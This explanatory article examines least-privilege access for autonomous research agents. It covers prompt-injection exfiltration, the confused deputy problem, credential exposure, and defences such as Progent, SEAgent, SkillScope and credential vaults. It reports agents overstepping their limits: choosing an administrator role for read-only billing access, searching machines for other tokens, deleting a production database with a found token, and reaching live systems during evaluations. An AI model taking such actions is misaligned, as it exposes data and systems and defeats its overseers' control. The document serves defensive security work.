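# Least-privilege access and data exfiltration by autonomous research agents

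## Research agents, data lakes and the principle of least privilege

A research agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that plans and runs many searches, queries and tool calls to answer a question, with little supervision. Companies use these agents to answer questions about their own business, such as why a product sold badly, and connect them to much of their data. Least privilege, a principle that has guided the design of secure computer systems since the 1970s, is that a program or person gets only the access its current task requires. It is hard to apply to research agents because nobody knows in advance exactly which data an open-ended question will require.

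The danger is exfiltration, the movement of data, whether deliberate or accidental, to a place or party not entitled to it. An agent cannot leak data it cannot read, so the scope of its access limits the damage a leak can do. The likelihood of a leak depends mainly on whose text the agent reads while working and on its egress, meaning any route by which data leaves a system, including web requests and search queries.

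### From question to report

*Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Anand, 2025) describes how Microsoft's commercial Researcher agent works. The agent first turns the user's question into a plan with subtasks, and may ask for clarification. In each round of research that follows, the model chooses a subtask, identifies what is missing, retrieves material, assesses its relevance to the original question, and saves useful findings to a "scratch pad". The rounds end when the new insight from a round (ΔI) falls below a small threshold (ε), and the model then combines its notes into a report with citations. The notation is a sketch, since Anand gives no unit for insight. The stopping rule it describes depends on new insight and does not account for how much data the agent has read or how sensitive that data was.

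In Anand's worked example, a user asks how Product P performed in the fourth quarter compared with industry trends. In the first round, the agent pulls the internal sales report and finds that one feature, F, drove the growth. In the second, it retrieves internal and external communications about F and searches the web for what competitors offer. Someone listing permitted sources from the question alone could not have known to include messages about F.

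Researcher is designed to read widely. It starts with a broad, shallow search across many kinds of source, and the model then chooses where to look more closely. In Microsoft's internal evaluations, it typically needed 30–50% more rounds on company questions than on public web data to reach the same coverage. Across about 1,000 test questions, its answers cited roughly ten sources each; 61.5% cited at least one company document, 58.5% a web page and 55.4% an email. These are a vendor's figures from an early version, and they count only the sources the agent cited, presumably fewer than it read. They still show that the agent routinely uses private and public material in the same task.

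Other products follow much the same course, though they differ in what they can reach:

- Researcher today, according to Microsoft, draws on the web and on the files, emails, meetings and chats that the user can access.
- OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a mode that can read the public web and uploaded files by default. It can also use eligible connected apps, such as Google Drive or SharePoint, when permissions and workspace settings allow. Users can edit the plan and change the sources while the research runs. In the connected apps the agent can read but not write.
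- AWS's *Amazon Quick Research* presents an agent that combines web search with documents and application data from SharePoint, Google Drive and Snowflake, a data platform.
- Snowflake (2026) made its own Deep Research mode generally available in July 2026. It splits a question into investigations that run in parallel over a company's tables and documents.
- Genie, from the data company Databricks, has an agent mode, formerly Research Agent, that plans, runs several database queries and adjusts to each result, as Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces* explains. Databricks' *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* record a beta feature from October that lets Genie agents both search and take actions in Google Drive and Microsoft 365. Databricks' *Search the web* covers public web search for two sibling tools, also in beta.

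A connector is a link that lets an agent search or read an outside system such as email, a file store or a database. Each new connector increases what the agent can find. A connector that also permits actions, as in Genie's case, may add a way for data to leave.

### Data lakes and a retailer's question

Much of what these agents search sits in a data lake, a central store that holds an organisation's tables, files and logs in many formats, for uses not fixed in advance. Tight permissions are hard to set for a lake because someone has to specify beforehand what each user needs, and the lake's value lies largely in questions that nobody had thought of when the data arrived. This is easier in a payroll system, whose designers can work out who needs to see what because the system has the single purpose of paying people.

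*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that the governing principles of data-protection law are to collect, keep and disclose no more data than a stated purpose requires. One kind of access control enforces this by comparing the purpose of each request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. If the organisation's stated purpose is as loose as "analytics", the comparison excludes very little. Databases can restrict access by row and column, but Lahjouji and Colaco point out that spreadsheets, logs and documents usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

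There is a serious case for leaving access wide. Databricks' *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie* describes a user who asked why two dashboards showed spikes in the same product's revenue on different dates. No single source held the answer. The agent had to search tables, internal documents and dashboards, work out how multi-day reports were set up, look up contract rates in pricing details, and correct its own early assumptions. Databricks says some of its customers have millions of such sources, and an analyst who had to request access to each one separately would probably have given up.

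Suppose a manager at a retailer asks the company's research agent why returns rose in one region. The agent can read 2,000 tables, staff email, shared files and the web. The answer turns out to be in three tables, which list orders, returns and products. The agent needs only a few aggregate figures from them, such as the monthly return rate by region and product line. It doesn't need customers' names or addresses, the other 1,997 tables or anyone's email. But this is clear only in hindsight, because when the manager asked the question, the cause could just as easily have been a change of courier that only the warehouse staff had discussed, or a competitor's offer that appeared only on the web.

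The retailer's greatest risk is a bulk export, the copying of a large share of a dataset out of the system that protects it, at once or in pieces. Blocking all large reads would also block legitimate research. To calculate a return rate, the database must read every order and return for the period, perhaps millions of rows, even if the agent receives only a dozen totals. The block would refuse this query, which reveals the least data, as well as the broad initial search the agent uses to find the three tables it needs.

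### Least privilege

The classic statement of the principle is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on multi-user computers. They wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations into the misuse of a privilege, because fewer programs could be responsible. They gave the military "need-to-know" rule as an example.

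One of their examples closely matches the retailer's case. In an airline's booking system, a clerk can make and cancel reservations for people whose names the clerk can supply. Staff who board a flight can also print the list of everyone booked on it. The airline may want to withhold such lists from the clerk so that the right level of management reviews any police request for one. Both the clerk and the boarding staff handle passenger records, so a permission defined only as "may read reservations" would not distinguish handling one named person's booking from obtaining the whole list.

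A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in the rules tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the system instead lists what to exclude, a mistake tends to let someone in, and ordinary use may never reveal it. The retailer is bound to have overlooked some of its 2,000 tables, and a list of exclusions would leave all of those open.

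It is hard to define the least set of privileges for an agent because its job changes with every request. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and an outsider can examine its code to check that it needs them. An agent has only a task described in ordinary language. If the user tells it to post a comment on issue 745 in a software tracker saying that the work is done, the right policy lets it open that page, write in the comment box, and do nothing else. That policy can't be written until the user makes the request, and it goes out of date when the user asks for something new.

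It is harder to write a policy for a research question than for their example. The instruction about issue 745 identifies its object, but "why did returns rise?" identifies hardly any of the data that might hold the answer. A policy based on the question alone will be too wide or too narrow unless it can change as the agent learns more. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that much of the complexity in protection systems comes from changing permissions during use, especially when a running program requests the change. They also said that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, and that a breach is a symptom of possible trouble that calls for a careful review of the design.

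Few builders seem to have done that review. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 agents for data analysis and found that over 90% lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms. This is weak evidence about the commercial products, because such mechanisms include far more than access control and few of the agents connected to live company databases. Lahjouji and Colaco more directly describe agents already in use, which they say often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

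### The confused deputy

Besides having too much access, a program can use legitimate access on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operators therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

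Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own right to the directory and the rights of whoever ran it. It should have used only the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify this to the operating system. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else.

The compiler had too much privilege, since it needed to write only to the statistics file but could write to a whole directory. Restricting it to that file would not have solved the problem, because a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output and overwritten it. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a capability the user had supplied, so a user without one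 for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

The retailer's agent is open to the same confusion, especially if it logs in through an account that all its users share. A store manager could then get answers from payroll tables that the manager isn't allowed to open, and every access check would pass. The compiler's code kept its two jobs separate and lacked only a way to indicate which one it was doing. A language model has no such firm division, which leaves the agent worse off than the compiler because a stranger can give it orders.

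### Exfiltration and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something it should not. In a prompt injection, the victim is often the user, who may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

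It works because the user's request, the web page and the email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. Models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. Developers cannot simply forbid them to act on what they read, because research consists largely of following leads, and a research agent that ignored everything it found along the way would be of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise one issue in a software tracker, finds that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. In their view, this differs from an attack in the provenance of the text that prompted the change to the task and in the scope of that change.

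Willison's "lethal trifecta" names three conditions which together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have influenced;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

The last of the three, a way to send data out, covers more than email. An agent can also leak data by loading an image from an outside address or by showing a link that the user clicks, because the address itself can contain the stolen data. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through, and he advises users to avoid combining the three. Willison (2026) writes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a log of cases that was still growing in July 2026, that the way out is generally the easiest of the three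 to remove.

The retailer's agent meets all three conditions once it has access to both the company's data and the web. Web search alone supplies two of them, because the pages are untrusted and each request sends text to an outside server. If the retailer turned off web search, the agent would still read untrusted content in staff email, since anyone can email the company. Without the private data, it would have nothing to research. The trifecta covers only theft, but an agent can also disclose data without an attacker, for example by entering an unannounced product's name into a public search engine.

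## How an agent comes to hold more access than its task needs

An agent logs in to other systems with credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens. It can use all the access these credentials give it, whether or not its task requires it. Much of the excess access is there before the task begins, because the people who set up the agent gave it broad credentials so that unexpected requests would not fail. An agent can also gain access while it works, by finding a credential with more permissions or asking for a broader role.

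### Where the user's identity disappears

Suppose a store manager asks the agent the retailer's question about returns. The manager signs in to the agent's application, so the application has a record of who is asking. The model then produces a tool call, such as a query for monthly returns by product line. The call contains the text of the query and usually nothing about the manager. The connector attaches a credential that an administrator stored when setting up the link, and sends the query and credential to the database. The database checks what the credential permits, runs the query and logs it. The credential may belong to a service account, which is a login for a piece of software, often shared by all its users. In that case, the log entry contains the account's name but not the manager's.

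The application may keep its own log, which includes the manager's name. To match the two logs, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both. Otherwise the investigator has to guess from the times, which works badly if forty managers asked questions that morning. Microsoft describes investigations that stall at this point. The logs show which tool the agent called, but they don't show who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was within the agent's intended scope.

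The shared account has two main alternatives. With delegated access, the agent acts with the rights of the user it serves. With a separate identity, each agent has its own login, which no other software uses.

| Arrangement | Identity the database receives | What its log shows | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | One account for all users, and sometimes for several agents | That the account ran a query | Any user can get whatever the account can read, and nobody can trace who asked |
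| Delegated access | The user, sometimes with the agent's name attached | Whose rights the agent used, but often not whether the person or the agent acted | The agent can reach everything the user can, including files the user has forgotten |
| Separate identity for each agent | The agent | Which agent acted, but not for whom unless the agent passes that on | The login has to cover the needs of every user, so one user can still borrow another's access |

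Delegated access is the closest of the three to Hardy's solution for the confused deputy, since the agent uses the user's rights to carry out the user's request. It stops the store manager from reading payroll through the agent, but it doesn't remove rights the manager should have lost years ago, such as access to the folder of a finished project. A broad search is good at finding such folders.

A separate identity mainly helps with accountability. The retailer can see what its research agent did and switch it off without breaking other software. But if every manager uses that agent, its login needs the combined access of them all, and the database cannot refuse a query that only some of them should be able to make. OffSeq's *Who Approved This Agent?* calls it "agentic authorization bypass" when people use an agent to do what they could not do directly. It rates agents shared across an organisation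 as riskier than personal ones, because they often have broad permissions and no clear owner. Microsoft advises logging the agent, its role and the user it acted for together, with an identifier that links each step to the next.

Estimates of how common each arrangement is depend heavily on the question asked. In *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 52% of organisations used workload identities (logins for software rather than people) for agents, 43% relied on shared service accounts and 31% let agents run under human users' identities. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers a different survey, in which only 3% said that their agents shared credentials or inherited them from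 user or service accounts. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. The Alliance's figures add up to 126%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and a company with one old shared account would count towards the 43%. The second survey apparently asked about company policy, and another 32.2% of its respondents required unique identities but didn't consistently enforce the rule.

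### Roles that grow and defaults that start wide

Permissions also expand over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to set up and the first job only requires reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, and instead of redesigning the role, it grants broader access than it intended. Some teams grant full administrator roles to get a pilot working and never reduce them. Adding connectors also widens access. Email, a file store and a ticketing system may each look harmless when reviewed separately, but an agent with all three can combine what it finds in them, and nobody has approved that combination.

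On a cloud platform, an agent's access may be too wide from the start. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. By default, an agent there ran with the permissions of a "service agent", a service account that Google manages on the customer's behalf. The researchers deployed an agent designed to give up its credentials, and with those credentials they could list and read every file in every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the retailer kept its data lake in buckets in that project, an agent meant to study returns would have had access to the whole lake.

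The demonstration required a malicious agent, but an ordinary agent with the same settings had the same excess access. The credentials also gave access to restricted Google software that the researchers' normal accounts could not reach, so Google's side of the platform did not follow least privilege either.

Google limits the credentials Unit 42 examined in two ways. A scope determines which Google services a credential may be used with, and a separate permission determines which resources the holder may touch. The default scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. But the default permissions did not include access to that data, which Unit 42 calls an effective boundary. The wide scopes would have mattered only if someone later granted the missing permission, perhaps without knowing how much the scopes already allowed.

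Google responded by documenting more clearly how Vertex AI uses these accounts and recommending that customers replace the default with their own service account. Customers can limit a custom account's access as much as they like, but someone then has to work out in advance which buckets the agent needs. The platform's designers know even less about what a customer will ask the agent, and a default with little access would make many first attempts fail. This may explain why the defaults are broad, although broad defaults reverse Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should start from no access.

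In separate research on the same platform, XM Cyber's *Double Agent* found that an attacker with minimal permissions could take over service agents with far greater ones. Google responded that the services were "working as intended". That response fits poorly with Google's own *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, which asks builders whether their agent has its own identity and "well-scoped credentials" limited to the data and tools it needs.

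### Agents that widen their own reach

In the cases so far, people or platforms granted the excess access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and related technical work, nearly set up excess access itself. Someone at Anthropic asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check detected the mismatch and stopped it. Anthropic does not say why the agent chose that role. One plausible reason is that an administrator role is certain to include billing, while finding the exact read-only role takes more work and may fail. An agent that aims only to complete the task has little reason to prefer the narrow role, because either role would give the person who asked working access.

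Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives further examples from an internal log of incidents. When one agent's login failed partway through a task, instead of asking for permission it searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other tokens it could use. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. It is hard to spot because each step resembles ordinary problem-solving.

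In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, found a token for the company's hosting provider and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that its founder, Jer Crane, did not know it also gave access to everything else, including stored data. No attacker was involved. The provider later recovered the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. A research agent that found such a token could gain access to data that nobody had connected it to.

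An agent sometimes gains extra access by using a credential that belongs to someone else. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, in which agents had permission to attack only a simulated network. While looking for a way in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. The institute had not told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, and it names this as a possible contributing cause.

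On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to computer security incidents, issued a warning in its *Advisories* and rated it critical. Several AI developers had told the agency that their models, while under research and evaluation, had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents read business records there, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials exposed in application settings and public code repositories, and through cloud roles that granted too much access. None of the organisations noticed until the developer reviewed its own records and told them.

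The advisory shows how useful poorly secured credentials and overly broad roles are to an agent that looks for them. The agents it describes came from outside, so it is not evidence about research agents that companies run on their own data. However, a company's own agent starts inside, where such credentials and roles are usually more common.

### What the surveys measure

Several surveys suggest that agents overstep very often, but the main ones were paid for by companies that sell protection against this. The headline of Mascellino's article comes from a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for the security vendor Cequence. It covered 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The 65% figure counts respondents who reported any agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access. According to the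 news site TechInformed, it combines 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. EMA does not break the impacts down by type or severity, so it is unknown how many involved data.

*New Cequence & EMA Research*, a summary by the study's sponsor, Cequence Security, states that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned", many of them with live credentials. But according to TechInformed, respondents were asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that failed to reach production. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, and the share of all pilots could be much smaller.

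A second survey, of 445 IT and security professionals, has the same kind of sponsor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) discloses that Zenity, which sells security for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 53% said agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said "never". Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who did not answer "never".

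The term is also broad. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to request a quote. A company would consider that fault much less serious than the copying of a customer database. In another of the Alliance's surveys, for the vendor Token Security, no respondent reported zero material impact on the business. Such uniform answers are better explained by the question or the sample than by the agents themselves.

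The answers about how companies grant access are probably more reliable than those about incidents, since a respondent can know the company's practice without having to detect or classify an incident. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. Another 38% said they gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. In the Alliance's survey of 228 professionals, 74% said that agents often received more access than necessary. Aembit, which manages access for agents, paid for that survey and helped to write it, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. However, the finding that agents often receive too much access is consistent with what Lahjouji and Colaco describe and what Unit 42 found in the defaults of a major platform.

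### Inherited faults and improvising agents

Some security writers think the attention to agents is misplaced because the real faults are old ones in how organisations grant permissions. Cosgrove (2026) takes this position in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. Duggal applies it to PocketOS in *Claude didn’t go rogue. Permissions did*, arguing that the trouble was an unrestricted token within reach, which a person could also have misused. Duggal's employer sells access management, but the point holds regardless, because the agent could have done little harm with a token that worked only for domains. CERT-In, which has no commercial interest, likewise concluded that the root weaknesses in all the incidents it had seen were "conventional".

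But the risk isn't entirely inherited, because it changes when one model replaces another under the same permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that in tests on coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates remained low. The billing case is also hard to explain as inherited risk, because the agent was about to grant an excessive role that nobody had granted before. It seems true that the agent could have succeeded only if its own login allowed it to grant administrator roles, which would be a familiar kind of permission fault. But that fault became more dangerous once an agent held the login.

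An agent's speed also matters. CERT-In found that agent tools had cut the time between a break-in and its final impact from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian organisations. This is the best-known figure for speed, but it does not apply to a research agent answering a manager's question, because criminals chose those tools for the attack.

Excess permissions used to be partly harmless because people lacked the time or curiosity to use them. Three hundred employees at the retailer might be able to open an old folder of customer records, yet none does for years. A research agent that searches everything it can access may open the folder the first time someone asks about customers. The permissions were wrong before the agent arrived, and correcting them is still the best fix. Many of the companies in EMA's survey rely on periodic access reviews, which leave such mistakes in place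 until the next review. A review at PocketOS would have helped only if it had found the token before the agent did.

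## Narrowing access to the task

Even if the retailer removed every outdated permission, its agent would still have far more access than it needs. An analyst may be entitled to read several hundred tables but need only three for a given question. To remove the excess, a company has to tie access to the task as well as to the person, and the usual controls do this only partly.

### From roles to rights for a single task

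The table lists five common controls, from the coarsest to the finest.

| Control | Who writes the rule | When the system checks it | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, such as "sales analyst" | An administrator, once for everyone in the job | When the user or agent opens a table | Which of the role's tables this question needs |
| Attribute rule, which compares properties of the user and of the data | A security team, relying on labels that data owners apply | At each request | Any distinction that the labels leave out |
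| Row and column filters | The table's owner | While the database runs a query | Whether a permitted row has anything to do with the question |
| Masking, which replaces values such as names with codes or blanks | The table's owner | Before the database returns results | What the unmasked columns reveal in combination |
| Short-lived right | An administrator sets the limits, and a person or program grants the right for one task | When the agent receives it and at each use until it expires | What happens to data the agent has already copied |

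Role-based access suits people because their jobs change slowly. Attribute-based rules adapt more easily. A rule that lets analysts read sales tables for their own region covers a new table as soon as someone labels it, but the rule fails if the label is wrong. Filters and masking restrict access within a table, so an analyst can use order records without seeing customers' names. They protect only data accessed through the database, not a spreadsheet that someone exported last year.

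When an agent needs extra rights temporarily, Microsoft advises companies to let those rights expire but keep the agent's identity permanent, so that its activity is logged under one identity over time. It also recommends building roles around small units of work, such as drafting a ticket, and limiting the data and the operation separately. An agent can then be allowed to read a dataset but not export it.

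Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured what a company gains by limiting an agent's permissions by task rather than by role. The test used 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was labelled with the permissions the task needed, from a list of 15. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared each control with giving an agent all 15. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted the required permissions from each task description raised this to 84.4%.

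However, 21% of the 100 tasks held back for testing lost at least one permission they needed, and Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should stay under 10%. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts wrongly removed permissions as reduced exposure. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly withheld permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary ones.

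For a data lake, the more serious weakness is that the list of permissions had only one for reading the database. This was also the permission that the small model most often granted unnecessarily. Even a perfect classifier using that list would have given the retailer's agent access to either all the tables in a database or none.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) finds the same coarseness in OAuth, the standard way for one online service to let another act for a user. A bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, even if the user has described one transfer exactly. The paper proposes using the user's task itself as the authorisation. The agent could then do only what the task requires and would keep no rights afterwards. This works well for a payment, because the request contains everything the rule needs, but not for the retailer's question.

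### From 2,000 tables to three

Suppose the retailer applies all five controls to that question. The numbers are illustrative. A role for sales and operations might reduce the 2,000 tables to 400 by excluding payroll, legal and personnel records. An attribute rule that admits only tables about orders, stock, delivery and products might then leave 60.

If the retailer adopted a stricter rule and barred every table labelled as personal data, the agent would lose the order records, because they contain names and addresses. It is better to allow the table and filter out those columns. Masking can replace each customer number with a consistent code, so the agent can still see whether a few customers account for most of the returns. However, the code also links all of a person's purchases, and someone who knows a few of them may be able to identify the rest.

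Row filters need similar care. An agent limited to the region in question couldn't tell whether returns had risen everywhere. Two years of detailed records for that region, with monthly totals for the others, would support the comparison at much lower risk than detailed records for every region.

The retailer can write the earlier rules without knowing what the manager will ask. For the last step, from 60 tables to three, someone or something has to read the question to choose the orders, returns and products tables. An administrator could do this for a weekly report, but not for every question that forty managers ask in a morning. A model therefore has to propose the narrower rule, and the difficulty is letting it do so without trusting it to obey the rule.

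### Deriving a policy from the request

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy, and an ordinary program between the agent and its tools enforces it. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the arguments, or values, that the agent passes to it. A rule might allow the agent to send a message only if the recipient is Alice.

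The process runs as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy.
2. The agent proposes a tool call. The program compares it with the policy, applying the "forbid" rules first, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.
3. After a permitted call, a model decides whether the policy may need updating. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so planted text in the result cannot influence this decision.
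4. If an update seems necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. Narrower rules take effect at once, and wider ones need approval.

The last step compares the tool calls that the old and new policies allow. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing new. Any other policy counts as an expansion, even one that drops ten permissions and adds one. Between approvals, the agent's permitted actions can therefore only shrink or stay the same, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if planted text has influenced the model that writes the policies.

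In the running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the next policy expands the agent's access and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow posts only to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows forwarding, so the program blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

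For the retailer, the first policy might permit queries on orders, returns and products, and a later request to search warehouse email would count as an expansion. Progent's rules test a tool's arguments, but a database query usually arrives as a single string, and a rule that looks for permitted table names in that string would be fragile. It is safer to give the agent a tool that takes the table name as a separate argument, or to have the database enforce the same limit through a short-lived permission.

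Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, which both ran the agent and wrote the policies. They approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. One of their two main benchmarks was AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the other benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

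The AgentDojo test mainly measured whether Progent could stop actions such as sending and paying, because a standing rule let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for any task. Progent also does not cover attacks that stay within what the task requires. If the retailer's question needs both the order records and a web search, a policy may permit both, and the agent could still put customer details into a search.

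### Central rules and rules for packaged skills

A company can also write its rules in advance and apply them to every task. This is mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets rules that the program cannot change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents in a framework called SEAgent. A language model first labels each tool and document store, for example by how sensitive its operations are and whether its contents come from a verified source. People then check the labels. SEAgent records which tools and stores have given the agent information, and checks this record against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks the agent from taking a sensitive action after reading unverified outside material, and another blocks it from sending email after reading highly sensitive personal data.

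SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0%. Ji and colleagues also tested it on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, to which they added attacks through poisoned document stores. Attack success rates there had ranged from about 7% to 80% across the types of attack, and SEAgent reduced all of them to 0%.

On API-Bank, a separate benchmark of usefulness with 214 tasks, the share of tool calls that matched the correct answer fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The share fell by 24 percentage points on tasks that needed two tools, but rose by 2 points on tasks with one tool and by 11 on tasks with three or more. In a version of the benchmark that put each task into a single request, SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unverified". This rule would often block a research agent that reads the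 web and then has to update a record.

SEAgent restricts what an agent may do after reading but hardly limits what it may read. Its labels also stay fixed during a task, and it allows any action that no rule matches, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder would deny it. With the rules in the test, the retailer's agent could read all 2,000 tables. The framework is therefore more useful for controlling where data goes than for limiting what the agent reads, and should be used alongside labels that follow the data.

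*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the excess access that agents gain through skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a procedure. One real skill was supposed to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. It also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the machine's network settings and command history.

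SkillScope tests whether a skill's actions are necessary. It generates tasks that the skill might serve and runs each one with and without the suspect action. If the run without the action still achieves the user's goal, the action was unnecessary for that task. SkillScope flags an action if it is unnecessary or if the request did not authorise it, then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for tasks that call for it.

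The main test used 200 human-labelled skills, half of which contained excessive actions. Rewriting the skills reduced the number of pairings of an excessive action with a task from 472 to 54, or by about 89%. Agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when Wu and colleagues deleted the flagged actions instead. Deletion did badly because an action that is excessive for one task is often essential for another. Wu and colleagues measured excess privilege, not attack success, so their results are not comparable with those for Progent or SEAgent.

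SkillScope also differs from both in leaving the final check on many conditions to the agent's own model, which has to interpret and follow sentences in the skill's instructions. Some of the 54 remaining cases arose because the agent overlooked the restriction among the surrounding text. A company that needs a firm limit would have to add one outside the model.

Removing something and trying again could still help the retailer with recurring questions, though not with questions asked only once. After a monthly returns report, the retailer could run the agent again without one of the tables and see whether the findings change. Over several months, this would produce a tested list of which tables the report needs.

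### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

A policy on tool calls does little good if the agent can read a password and use it another way. The usual advice is to keep credentials out of the model's context, which is all the text the model receives while it works. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* how a key that a user pastes into a chat spreads. The system may copy it into the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, code the agent writes and error messages, all of which exist to retain information. Planted instructions can then get the agent to reveal or misuse the key. Many keys work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can keep using one long after the agent's session ends.

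A credential vault avoids these copies. The agent names the connector but never receives the key. A trusted component outside the agent's environment adds the key to the request only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector. If planted text causes the agent to contact another site, the request arrives without the key.

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault sold by their own employer, Corvic. In September 2026 they ran 16 probes from inside the environment where the agent's code runs, and all had the expected result. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no key, and searches of the environment's settings and the usual file locations found none. Test sites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no key either. The probes did not cover redirects, in which a registered address passes a request on to another site, and Kenney and colleagues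 describe the study as small and "not a certification". A second connector did not work because the vault put the key in a different part of the request from the one the provider expected.

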